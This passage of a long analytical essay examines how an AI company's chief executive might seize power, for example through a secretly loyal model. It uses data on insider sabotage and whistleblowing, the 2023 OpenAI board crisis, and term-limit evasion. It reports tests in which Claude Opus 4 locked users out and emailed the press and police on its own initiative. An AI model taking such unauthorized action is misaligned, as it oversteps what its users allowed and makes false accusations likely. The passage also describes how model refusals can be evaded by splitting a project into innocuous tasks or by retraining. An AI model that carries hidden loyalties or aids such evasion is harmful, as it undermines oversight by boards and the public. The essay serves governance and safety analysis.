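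The Japanese rebellion collapsed after the emperor, who had more authority than any general, took a clear position that everyone heard about. A board could try to do the same by telling all staff in advance that nobody, including the chief executive, may train a model to serve one person. Each engineer would then know that their colleagues had heard the same rule, and the chief executive would find it harder to claim that everyone had agreed to break it. But a board has less authority than an emperor regarded as divine, and the rule would have to reach staff without going through the chief executive.

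### When AI does the helpers' work

All of this assumes that leaders need people. Davidson argues that this need has always limited them. A president attempting a self-coup needs officials and soldiers to carry out his orders, and many of them have ethical standards. He has to offer them an ideology or other justification they can support, which rules out the most blatant moves. In the United States, he would also have to win over soldiers who are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. AI systems doing the same work could follow his instructions with far fewer objections.

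A simple calculation shows how much the number of helpers could matter. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of refusing to take part. The chance that nobody refuses is

- 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% with 50 helpers
- 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% with five helpers.

The 5% is invented, and the calculation treats each refusal as independent, which Milgram's and Singh's work suggests is wrong. People refuse more readily when they see others refuse. If AI replaces the few people who would have refused first, it also removes the example that might have led their colleagues to do the same. (It leaves fewer human witnesses too, which the next section discusses.)

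Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reports that AI already does a lot of its work. According to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

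An executive at Anthropic may still need the people who decide what to build and check the results, even if they write no code, and these are the people who could refuse. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that the executive could do without 80% of the engineers. The 26% figure is more relevant because it concerns who directs the work. Humans still lead about three quarters of the work, but the AI-led share was negligible only six months earlier.

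### Models that refuse

One response is to make AI systems refuse as some people would. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

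The constitution tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gain it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still constrain them, and whether they act openly. The chief executive would have permission to act, but he would do badly on these questions.

Davidson and colleagues want similar rules at every developer, including one that requires AI systems doing AI research to refuse to help anyone get around security. They also recommend that several independent groups try hard to make the models break the rules, because writing them down is not enough.

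Refusal works only if the model can tell what it is helping with. Milgram's volunteers were most compliant when they did a supporting task, and a chief executive could divide his project into such tasks. One copy of the model might sort training data, another might write tests and a third might adjust a setting, and each request could look harmless. A human engineer might hear about the rest of the project from colleagues, but a copy of a model may see nothing beyond its own task. Strict refusals could also block legitimate research on hidden loyalties.

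### Who controls the refusal

But the person who controls training can get around the model's refusal by ordering a new round of training that weakens it, or by using an internal version that never had it. Anthropic's constitution says that it covers the company's general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. It also asks Claude not to resist retraining by deception or sabotage. This is for safety, because people need to be able to correct a model whose values have turned out wrong, but it applies even if the person retraining Claude has bad intentions. If Claude has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by its developer, it should at most stop helping.

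The first reply is that somebody has to do the retraining. If the existing models refuse to help, the chief executive needs human engineers again, and some of them may refuse too. This reply is strong as long as he has no access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security that prevents unauthorized use of such versions, even by senior executives.

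They worry that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but point out that no one person can remove government oversight, or terms of service that a developer enforces through the technology itself. Other safeguards will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand why they exist. If many leaders would act only on a clear opportunity, a safeguard that makes gaining power slow and uncertain may be enough to deter them.

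Finally, they argue that leaders who don't yet know who will end up with the most powerful AI have good reason to support limits that bind everyone, because the limits protect them from their rivals. This argument gets weaker as one company or government pulls ahead, since its leaders then have less to fear from rivals.

Given these replies, refusal is a useful check on a chief executive, but mainly when someone outside his control can see changes to the training and block access to unrestricted models. It should work much better against a middle manager or an engineer, who can't order a new round of training.

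One AI system's refusal also doesn't stop others from helping. Davidson points out that a leader wouldn't need every military robot to be loyal to him. If 10% were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough.

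## Whether colleagues would notice, report and be heard

An engineer who can't stop the chief executive's project can still tell somebody about it. In research on disgruntled insiders, colleagues usually noticed something wrong. This seems likely to hold for executives too, because a plan that needs a team also has witnesses. But noticing doesn't prevent anything unless the colleague reports it and the person who receives the report acts. The most encouraging numbers are only about noticing, the first of the three steps in this reporting chain.

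### What the saboteurs' colleagues knew

The 2005 sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues contains three figures that people easily run together:

- In about 78% of cases, people at work had noticed worrying behaviour (97% of 80%).
- In about 20%, coworkers had information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities (64% of 31%).
- In 13%, someone detected the attack by non-technical means, such as a coworker's observation or the insider's own admission.

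That is roughly 38, 10 and 6 of the 49 cases. The 38 cases are less reassuring than they sound, because most of the colleagues seem to have known only that the insider was difficult, not that he was planning anything.

Fifty-eight percent of the saboteurs told somebody about their negative feelings, their grievances or an interest in causing harm, and 20% made a direct threat. They usually made these threats to someone other than the target, and only one insider threatened his target directly. Before deleting his employer's billing system, the man who had promised "very little effort" emailed a relative and a former coworker about his intention to harm the company. Nothing in the account suggests that either of them warned the company.

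Keeney and colleagues don't say how many of the coworkers who knew about a plan told a manager. Their study also couldn't measure how often reporting works, because an attack stopped by a coworker's warning usually leaves no incident to investigate and so never enters the sample. The 20% is therefore evidence that a coworker's knowledge sometimes fails to prevent harm, but we can't calculate from it how often that happens.

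The 78% figure does not carry over to the hypothetical chief executive, because he is unlikely to be late or do poor work. The 20% figure could well be higher for him, because he has to give his team instructions, whereas most saboteurs could keep their plans to themselves. But an engineer who sees only an odd batch of training data or a skipped test may not think there is anything to report.

### Who exposes senior people

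Tips are the most common way that organizations discover fraud. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its 2026 survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, and that 55% of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly

0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

of all the frauds. ACFE doesn't publish this figure by the perpetrator's rank, so nobody can say from its data whether employees are less likely to expose an executive than a clerk.

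Other results in the survey suggest that colleagues who report an executive might not be heard. When whistleblowers went to a person rather than a hotline, 32% of them started with their direct supervisor. That makes sense if the thief is a coworker, but it won't help much if the supervisor is carrying out the chief executive's orders. Examiners named a poor tone at the top as the main weakness behind 20% of frauds by owners and executives, compared with 7% of all frauds. After a fraud was discovered, organizations told management in 64% of cases and the board in only 25%.

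Organizations with a formal reporting channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Organizations with a channel probably also have better controls in general, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. Fewer than 1% of examiners blamed a fraud mainly on the lack of a reporting mechanism. Most organizations seem to have some way to report, and the harder problem is getting people to use it to report someone powerful.

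The best evidence about senior people comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous. They also removed cases in which someone other than management had started the fraud, so nearly all the remaining cases concern the conduct of people at or near the top. They then read around 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light.

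| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than auditors or the securities regulator did, although exposing fraud wasn't their job. Dyck and colleagues think this is because employees learn about a fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. So employees do sometimes report their leaders. Their 17% share is lower than the 24% in the ACFE survey, as one would expect if rank discourages reporting, but the samples differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence of this. The 17% may also be too low, since an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who then got the credit.

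Employees who came forward often suffered for it. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of those who were named, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The numbers are small. Employees exposed about 37 of the 216 cases (17%), and about 20 of those whistleblowers were named, of whom about 16 or 17 reported such treatment. These reports are also the whistleblowers' own allegations. Still, people who expected even worse treatment presumably kept quiet, so the sample may understate the harm that employees risk by coming forward.

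### Closeness brings knowledge and reasons for silence

The people who know most about a chief executive's plans are the ones around him, such as the chief scientist, the head of research and the general counsel. They attend the meetings, and they can tell an unusual order from a normal one. But they also owe him their jobs, may hold shares worth millions, and have often worked with him for years. Some will have approved part of the project themselves, so a report about him would also be a report about them. (This can work in the other direction, since Dyck and colleagues think that many employee whistleblowers came forward mainly to avoid legal liability for a fraud they were involved in.)

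A global survey by the accounting firm EY (2024) gives some evidence that senior people keep quiet. Forty-three percent of board members said they had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct in the last two years, compared with 19% of employees. About four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting, compared with 16% of employees. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the firm surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories.

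Directors hear about more misconduct than junior staff do, so the gap between 43% and 19% doesn't show that directors with a concern are more likely to stay silent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of directors and 26% of employees had a concern of some kind. Then 72% of those directors (43/60) and 73% of those employees (19/26) kept a concern to themselves. The two groups would be about equally likely to stay silent, and the whole gap would come from directors knowing about more misconduct.

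The survey also splits its answers by the respondent's rank, though splitting them by the wrongdoer's rank would be more useful. Only one of its results is about the wrongdoer. In that result, 31% of respondents said that their organization tolerates unethical behaviour when the people involved are senior or high performers, and a successful chief executive is both.

Other surveys confirm that fear of retaliation is common, though they contain little about leaders. Jaeger summarizes a survey by ECI, an American ethics body, in which 46% of people worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, in both 2020 and 2023. The figure was only 22% in a 2011 American survey described by the CFA Institute. In that survey, 46% of the people who had seen wrongdoing and said nothing gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

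A small example shows how knowledge and willingness trade off. Suppose that an engineer in another department has a 2% chance of learning about the hidden loyalty, and a 30% chance of reporting it if he does. The chief scientist has a 90% chance of learning about it but only a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that each of them ends up making a report is

- 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% for the engineer
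- 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% for the chief scientist.

The chief scientist is still the more likely source, even though he is much less willing to talk. His willingness would have to fall below about 0.7% before the engineer became the more likely source. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a board should work hard to make it safe for the few people at the top to talk.

### Counting witnesses

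If *n* people know about a plan and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05, the chance that at least one witness reports is 64% with twenty witnesses and 14% with three. Having fewer witnesses is the main way replacing staff with AI could weaken the reporting chain. If AI replaced seventeen of the twenty, each of the remaining three would need a 29% chance of reporting to bring the overall chance back to 64%.

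The formula assumes that witnesses decide independently, but people who work for the same boss don't. They hear the same cover story, depend on him for pay and promotion, and have seen what happened to the last person who complained. If he persuades them all that the board has approved the project, they stay silent for the same reason.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is an even chance that the team is too frightened or too well deceived for anyone to report. Otherwise, each member has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5% per person, but the results are quite different:

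| Witnesses | Independent | Same boss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The shared boss makes almost no difference with three witnesses, but takes away much of the benefit of having twenty. The chance that someone reports never rises above 50%, however many witnesses there are, because half of the time nobody will talk. It can go higher only if some witnesses have a different boss, as an outside evaluator or a security team that reports to the board would.

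People may also become less willing to report as the group grows, because each assumes that somebody else will do it. In a well-known experiment from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a person having a seizure. When students thought they were the only one listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% when they thought one other person was listening and 31% when they thought there were four others. Putting these into the formula gives

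- one listener: 85%
- two listeners: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%
- five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%.

The extra listeners did not make it more likely that someone would help, because each person's willingness to help fell just enough to offset the larger number of people. This is a rough inference, since each session had only one real student and the other voices were recordings. Reporting a chief executive is also slower and riskier than calling for help. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a large team is automatically safe.

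But one person's report may also encourage others to come forward, as often happens in scandals. Although this doesn't change the chance of a first report, it should make that report much more likely to succeed, because a board will find it harder to dismiss five people than one.

### When the recipient has to act

In the Enron scandal, for example, a warning reached someone who didn't do enough about it. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounting. Lay was responsible for the company she was complaining about. He asked Enron's regular law firm to look into it, and the lawyers decided that a wider investigation was unnecessary. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. The press called Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because they were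 looking for whoever started the process that exposed the fraud.

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is more instructive, because it shows what can happen when senior colleagues' complaints about a chief executive reach a board that has the authority to act and uses it. It isn't a case of a leader using AI to gain power, and neither the board nor the later review accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of that.

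OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board controlled it. The board's six members included Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had all helped to found the company.

Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He testified that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and had set executives against each other. He had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*.

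Murati also complained about Altman, testifying that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes one instance in which Altman told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and three other directors removed Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave almost no details. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them.

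By November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and later called his signing a "Hail Mary" because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever and two of the other directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

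Murati had complained about Altman, but she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared that the company was about to fall apart. A person can report misconduct hoping that somebody will correct it, then oppose the recipient's response as too drastic.

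### Altman's side and the later review

Altman has called the episode an "incredible betrayal" that was very public and very painful. When a lawyer asked him in court about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He also testified that the founders created OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every subject). In his account, Elon Musk, another founder, had wanted total control.

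After Altman's return, OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The company published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board and Altman had stopped trusting each other, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances hadn't caused the decision to remove him. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond.

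The 2026 testimony came from Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit over OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury's verdict didn't settle whether the board was right to remove Altman. Several witnesses also had interests at stake. Musk, Sutskever and Murati all run or have founded competing AI companies. But Sutskever also had a good financial reason not to damage OpenAI, because he still owns shares in it that he valued at about $7 billion.

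People could draw three different lessons from this. One is that the board never really had the power to remove Altman, since his staff and largest investor could take the company's most valuable asset, its people, elsewhere. Another is that the board had the power but wasted it by refusing to explain itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody had given him a clear reason, and described the episode as "amateur city". The third is that the employees were right and corrected the board's mistake in removing Altman.

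The evidence doesn't settle which of these is closest to the truth. Money also played a part, because the crisis threatened a share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and many employees expected to sell shares in it. Microsoft's offer also meant that employees risked little by threatening to leave. Most of the people who signed the letter hadn't seen the complaints that Sutskever and Murati had made in private, so they had only one vague sentence to weigh against what they knew of their leader.

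A board with proof of a hidden loyalty would have a much stronger case than OpenAI's directors presented, but it might still lose if it announced the removal in one sentence on a Friday afternoon. Before it acts, a board should have evidence it can show to staff, a successor who has agreed to serve, and an understanding with major investors about what they will do. It also needs to prepare without alerting the chief executive, which is hard because preparing means telling more people.

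Acting on a report is where rank makes the most difference. An employer that learns about a plan like Davis Lu's can suspend him in an afternoon, and hardly anyone will threaten to resign over it. If we multiply the steps, a 64% chance of a report and an even chance that the board acts and makes its decision stick give only

0.64 × 0.5 = 32%.

Adding witnesses could raise this to 50% at most. A board that had already done everything else would gain more from improving how it receives reports.

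### What the law protects

California has the most developed law on AI whistleblowers in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bans developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate.

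Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception is a sensible safeguard against powerful insiders because it lets a report about the chief executive reach the board without passing through him, but it works only if the people who run the channel don't tell him about the report.

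The law has two gaps that matter for the invented case. First, it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who prepares training data might not qualify. Second, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive has not clearly escaped its developer's control, and he may not intend to kill anyone. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if the project contradicted the safety framework that the law requires the company to publish and follow.

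A more general California law protects employees who report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law, but authorized misuse may be legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover all employees and contractors who work on AI, and protect reports about violations of federal law, security weaknesses and failures to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. A plan to seize control of government systems could plausibly count as a danger to national security, so this bill fits a power grab better than SB 53 does.

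The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation and requires employers to justify any punishment. It was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel, but the directive would probably do little to protect his job.

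It isn't clear how much difference such protection makes. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect on employees' reports of fraud, but their data end only two years after the act passed. Financial rewards seem to help more. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Research that Chicago Booth describes found that exposure to American laws with such rewards lowered the probability of accounting fraud by about 7%.

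Neither SB 53 nor the AI Office's channel offers whistleblowers a reward. A reward for reporting a power grab would be hard to design, because rewards are usually a percentage of recovered money, and a chief executive who trains a loyal model may not have taken any. A fixed payment is possible, but it could encourage false reports.

### AI models as witnesses

If AI systems take over the work of people who might have reported the chief executive, perhaps the AI could report him instead. Some models already do something like this in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic described tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to a company's systems, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to act boldly. The model sometimes locked users out or emailed the press and law enforcement. In one test, it found signs that a drug company had falsified clinical trial data and wrote to the regulator.

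Later tests suggest that this behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a 2025 paper by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, tested several families of models in invented companies and found large differences between them. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed routine to follow. Real work at an AI company is complex and involves many tools and routines, so the simpler tests may exaggerate how often a model would report there.

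False alarms are a serious problem. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, along with a small study of whistleblowing. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic thought the models might be responding more to the pattern of a scandal story than to actual harm.

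Even a low error rate would produce far more false reports than true ones. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month, and ten of them involve real misconduct. If the model reports 90% of the misconduct and wrongly reports 0.1% of the innocent tasks, it will make nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred would be true. For half of them to be true, the model could wrongly report only about one innocent task in 110,000. Somebody could also plant evidence to make a model accuse a rival.

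Anthropic's constitution says it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe human misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. But for now it asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, on the grounds that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, and it may use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has given it.

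An authorized channel of this kind seems the most promising version of the idea. A board could permit every internal model to flag certain events, such as an instruction to hide a training run from directors, and have a small independent team check the reports. Limiting the channel to a few clearly defined events would reduce false alarms, and a wrong report would take an hour of someone's time rather than lead to a police investigation. But the board would have to control the channel, because a chief executive who can retrain a model can also train it not to report him.

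Copies of a model have the same training, so if one copy doesn't detect a problem with an instruction, the others usually won't either. In the formula, a thousand copies are therefore closer to one witness than to a thousand. A board could get a second witness by having another developer's model read the same records, provided that the chief executive chooses neither the model nor the records.

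## Whether risk still peaks around departure

A security team usually knows when an employee is leaving, so it can easily watch him more closely around that date. There is good reason to do this with technical staff. In the 2005 sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues, 59% of the insiders had already left when they attacked. Employers had fired about 14 of these former insiders (48%) and laid off about two (7%), while about 11 (38%) had resigned.

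Only 43% of all the insiders still had authorized access. Others used accounts that nobody had closed, and 31% got in even though their employer had disabled their access. One company disabled a dismissed administrator's account immediately, but forgot about his remote access and didn't change the system's master password. He took the system down for three days.

The danger can start before someone leaves and last for months afterwards. An application developer who lost his job just before Christmas broke in three weeks later with a coworker's password, and broke in again about six weeks after that. A graphic artist was still employed when he vandalized his company's website. The company president had told him earlier that day that the company planned to suspend him.

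Insiders also tend to prepare before they leave. Sixty-two percent of the saboteurs planned the harm in advance. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak re-examined 30 of the 49 cases in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008) and found that 75% of the insiders had created ways into the system that management didn't know about. Many set up the attack while they still had the privileges of their job. Employers therefore often had their best chance to prevent the damage before the insider left, even though most of it came afterward.

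### Thefts before leaving

People who steal confidential information also tend to do it near the end of their employment. In 48 cases from CERT's collection, more than half of the insiders stole at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, tried to work out how far back an employer should look. They used 26 cases with exact dates for the last theft and the departure, and fitted a curve to the gaps. Counting back from the leaving date, the curve gives each day a 2.049% chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The chance that the last theft falls within the final 60 days is then

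1 − (1 − 0.02049)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.71,

and their simulation gave about 70%. Reviewing only the last three weeks would catch slightly more than 30%, and going back further than about 130 days would add little.

These numbers are shaky. The researchers call the results preliminary and admit that the curve doesn't fit the data well. They also kept only cases in which the insider stole something, then left, and was found out afterwards, so the sample excludes any insider whose employer caught him before he left. Of the 93 thefts in the database, 45 either didn't happen in this order or had no record of the order, and another 22 had no usable dates, which left 26.

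Measuring the last theft also makes theft look more concentrated around departure than it is. Someone who copies files once a month for five years will commit his last theft within about a month of leaving, although nearly all his thefts came earlier. The 70% figure is a reasonable guide to what share of departing thieves a two-month review might catch, but much weaker evidence that employees rarely steal at other times.

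Thieves who recruit others seem to start earlier. In the 2009 theft study, Moore and colleagues found that the theft took place a month or more before the insider left in 43% of the "ambitious leader" cases. One woman sent documents to a company abroad for almost two years before she resigned.

### Which mechanism an executive shares

These figures have two different causes. Saboteurs are angry about losing a job and can still get into the system, while thieves want something useful for the next job and have to take it while they have access.

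The second mechanism should apply to executives almost directly. An executive who leaves to start a rival company wants the same things as a departing engineer, and he can take more of them. Anthony Levandowski, who helped lead Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, according to Google's sister company Waymo. He resigned the following month to start his own company, which Uber bought later that year. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though President Trump later pardoned him. The gap between the downloads and the resignation fits within a 60-day window.

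An executive leaving an AI developer could take a copy of a model, its training data or the people who know how to build the next one. The people may be the most valuable of these, and hiring them away is often legal. California courts generally won't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But none of this gives the executive power unless the new venture also has enough computing power to train and run powerful models.

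Revenge through an account the company forgot to close probably matters less with chief executives. A chief executive's power comes mostly from his position, which lets him give orders, spend the company's money and decide how its models behave, and he couldn't do any of these with an old password.

This could change as AI takes over more of the work. An account that can direct thousands of AI agents may let a departed executive keep much more of his power than an old email login would. The standard advice to close every account would then matter more for executives than for engineers.

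### When removal looms

Davis Lu couldn't keep his job by sabotaging Eaton's systems, but a leader may be able to keep his by seizing power. The most dangerous time could therefore be when he expects to lose his job but can still prevent it.

Suppose that the chief executive values his present job, with a board above him, at 10 points and unchecked control at 20. Losing the job is worth nothing to him, and a failed power grab costs him 5. If he does nothing, he keeps his job with probability *s*. If he attempts a power grab, it succeeds with probability *p*. Trying is better for him when

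20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 10*s*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.2 + 0.4*s*.

| Chance of keeping his job if he does nothing | Chance of success he needs before trying is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 0% | 20% |

The points are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A secure leader has reason to try to gain power only if he has a good chance of success, while one who is sure to lose his job has little to lose by taking the risk.

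On the other hand, people may desert a leader who seems to be on his way out, which lowers *p* as well. A popular leader with a 70% chance of success has more reason to act than one on his way out with a 15% chance. Under the model, therefore, the danger doesn't always peak just before removal, and AI could make secure leaders more dangerous by raising their chance of success above 60%.

### Presidents with a fixed leaving date

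Presidents with term limits are a good test because everyone knows in advance when they are due to leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in office. Excluding the world's strongest democracies, the share was about half.

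About two thirds of the attempts succeeded, so of all the presidents who reached the end of their term, roughly

1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 22%

tried to stay and managed it. For comparison, hardly any employees attack their company's computers when they leave. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the presidents include autocrats who faced little opposition, but the difference is enormous.

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright. Two thirds of the attempts involved amending it, which has to happen while the president still has the authority and the votes. Other presidents had friendly judges reinterpret the term limit, or adopted a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count of terms. These methods closely resemble authorized misuse, and they all have to begin before the president leaves office.

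The reasons for failure matter for companies too. Amendments failed about 40% of the time, mostly because of popular resistance. Versteeg and colleagues think people resist partly because an amendment is highly visible and gives them something to organize around. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt, and courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

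A board should probably not rely on a committee that the chief executive has filled with allies, even if the rules give that committee the final say. It would do better to require that any change to his powers be public and take time. But popular resistance may not work as well in a company, because staff may prefer the chief executive to the board, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023.

The term-limit figures show that many leaders try to stay when their time is up, but not that leaders are less dangerous earlier. Showing that would require data on how many leaders attempt a takeover in, say, their second year.

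### Leaders who move early

The evidence on takeovers in general fits a single peak before departure less well. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, collected 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They count any expansion of power driven by the leader, including closing a parliament or avoiding a term limit. Even if every leader's first takeover came when he was about to lose office, that would leave

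495 − 279 = 216

later ones, or 44% of the total. A leader who has succeeded once often goes further. Some of the 216 may be stages of one long takeover, but that also counts against the idea of a short window.

Some leaders expand their power early, while they are strong. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, less than two years into his first term, with the support of the army and most of the public. He later argued that the new constitution of 1993 had reset his term limit, so the early takeover also made it easier for him to stay in office at the end. Hugo Chávez also acted early, and Venezuela had a new constitution within a year of his taking office in 1999.

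In December 2022, by contrast, Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress hours before it was due to vote on removing him. The army and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him the same day. His timing fits the idea that danger rises as removal approaches, but his failure shows that a leader who is already weak may have waited too long to succeed.

These are only three cases, and two are from the same country. Baturo and Tolstrup's data include the time each leader took to begin a takeover, so researchers could use them to compare leaders who faced removal with leaders who didn't. Until someone makes that comparison for AI companies as well as governments, it seems safest to expect danger both when a leader is about to lose power and when he suddenly becomes strong enough to take more.

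### Chief executives' last years

Research on chief executives' last years is less helpful here than the political data. In 1991 the accounting researchers Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported that chief executives in research-heavy industries tended to spend less on research and development in their final years, when the returns would come after they had left. The effect was weaker among those who owned more of their company's shares.

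In 1993 Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman found that poor performance explains most of the changes in spending and profits around a chief executive's departure. A struggling company cuts its research budget and replaces its chief executive, so the two can coincide even if he isn't acting selfishly. Later studies haven't fully settled the question.

Even if Dechow and Sloan are right that retiring executives neglect the future, that is very different from refusing to leave. A secretly loyal model is a long-term investment, so an executive who looks forward to retirement has little reason to build one. A planned retirement is therefore a poor warning sign on its own.

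The finding about shares is more useful, because it suggests that what an executive expects to have after he leaves affects how he behaves beforehand. In the example above, suppose a dignified exit, with his money and reputation intact, is worth 5 points instead of nothing. A chief executive certain to lose his job would then need a 40% chance of success, rather than 20%, before trying to seize power. Giving him some reason to leave quietly could therefore be worthwhile, even though generous exit terms can look like a reward for bad behaviour. But a board shouldn't promise to overlook crimes.

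### Suspending an executive's access

When an employee is leaving, the personnel department usually first tells the computer staff, who review what the employee has accessed and report anything suspicious to whoever owns the data. Moore and colleagues state two assumptions behind this procedure: that the organization knows about the departure in advance and that the harm comes afterwards.

Neither assumption is safe for a chief executive. He may learn of the board's plans before the personnel department does, and he could do the most serious harm while still in office. Everyone involved in the procedure also works for him.

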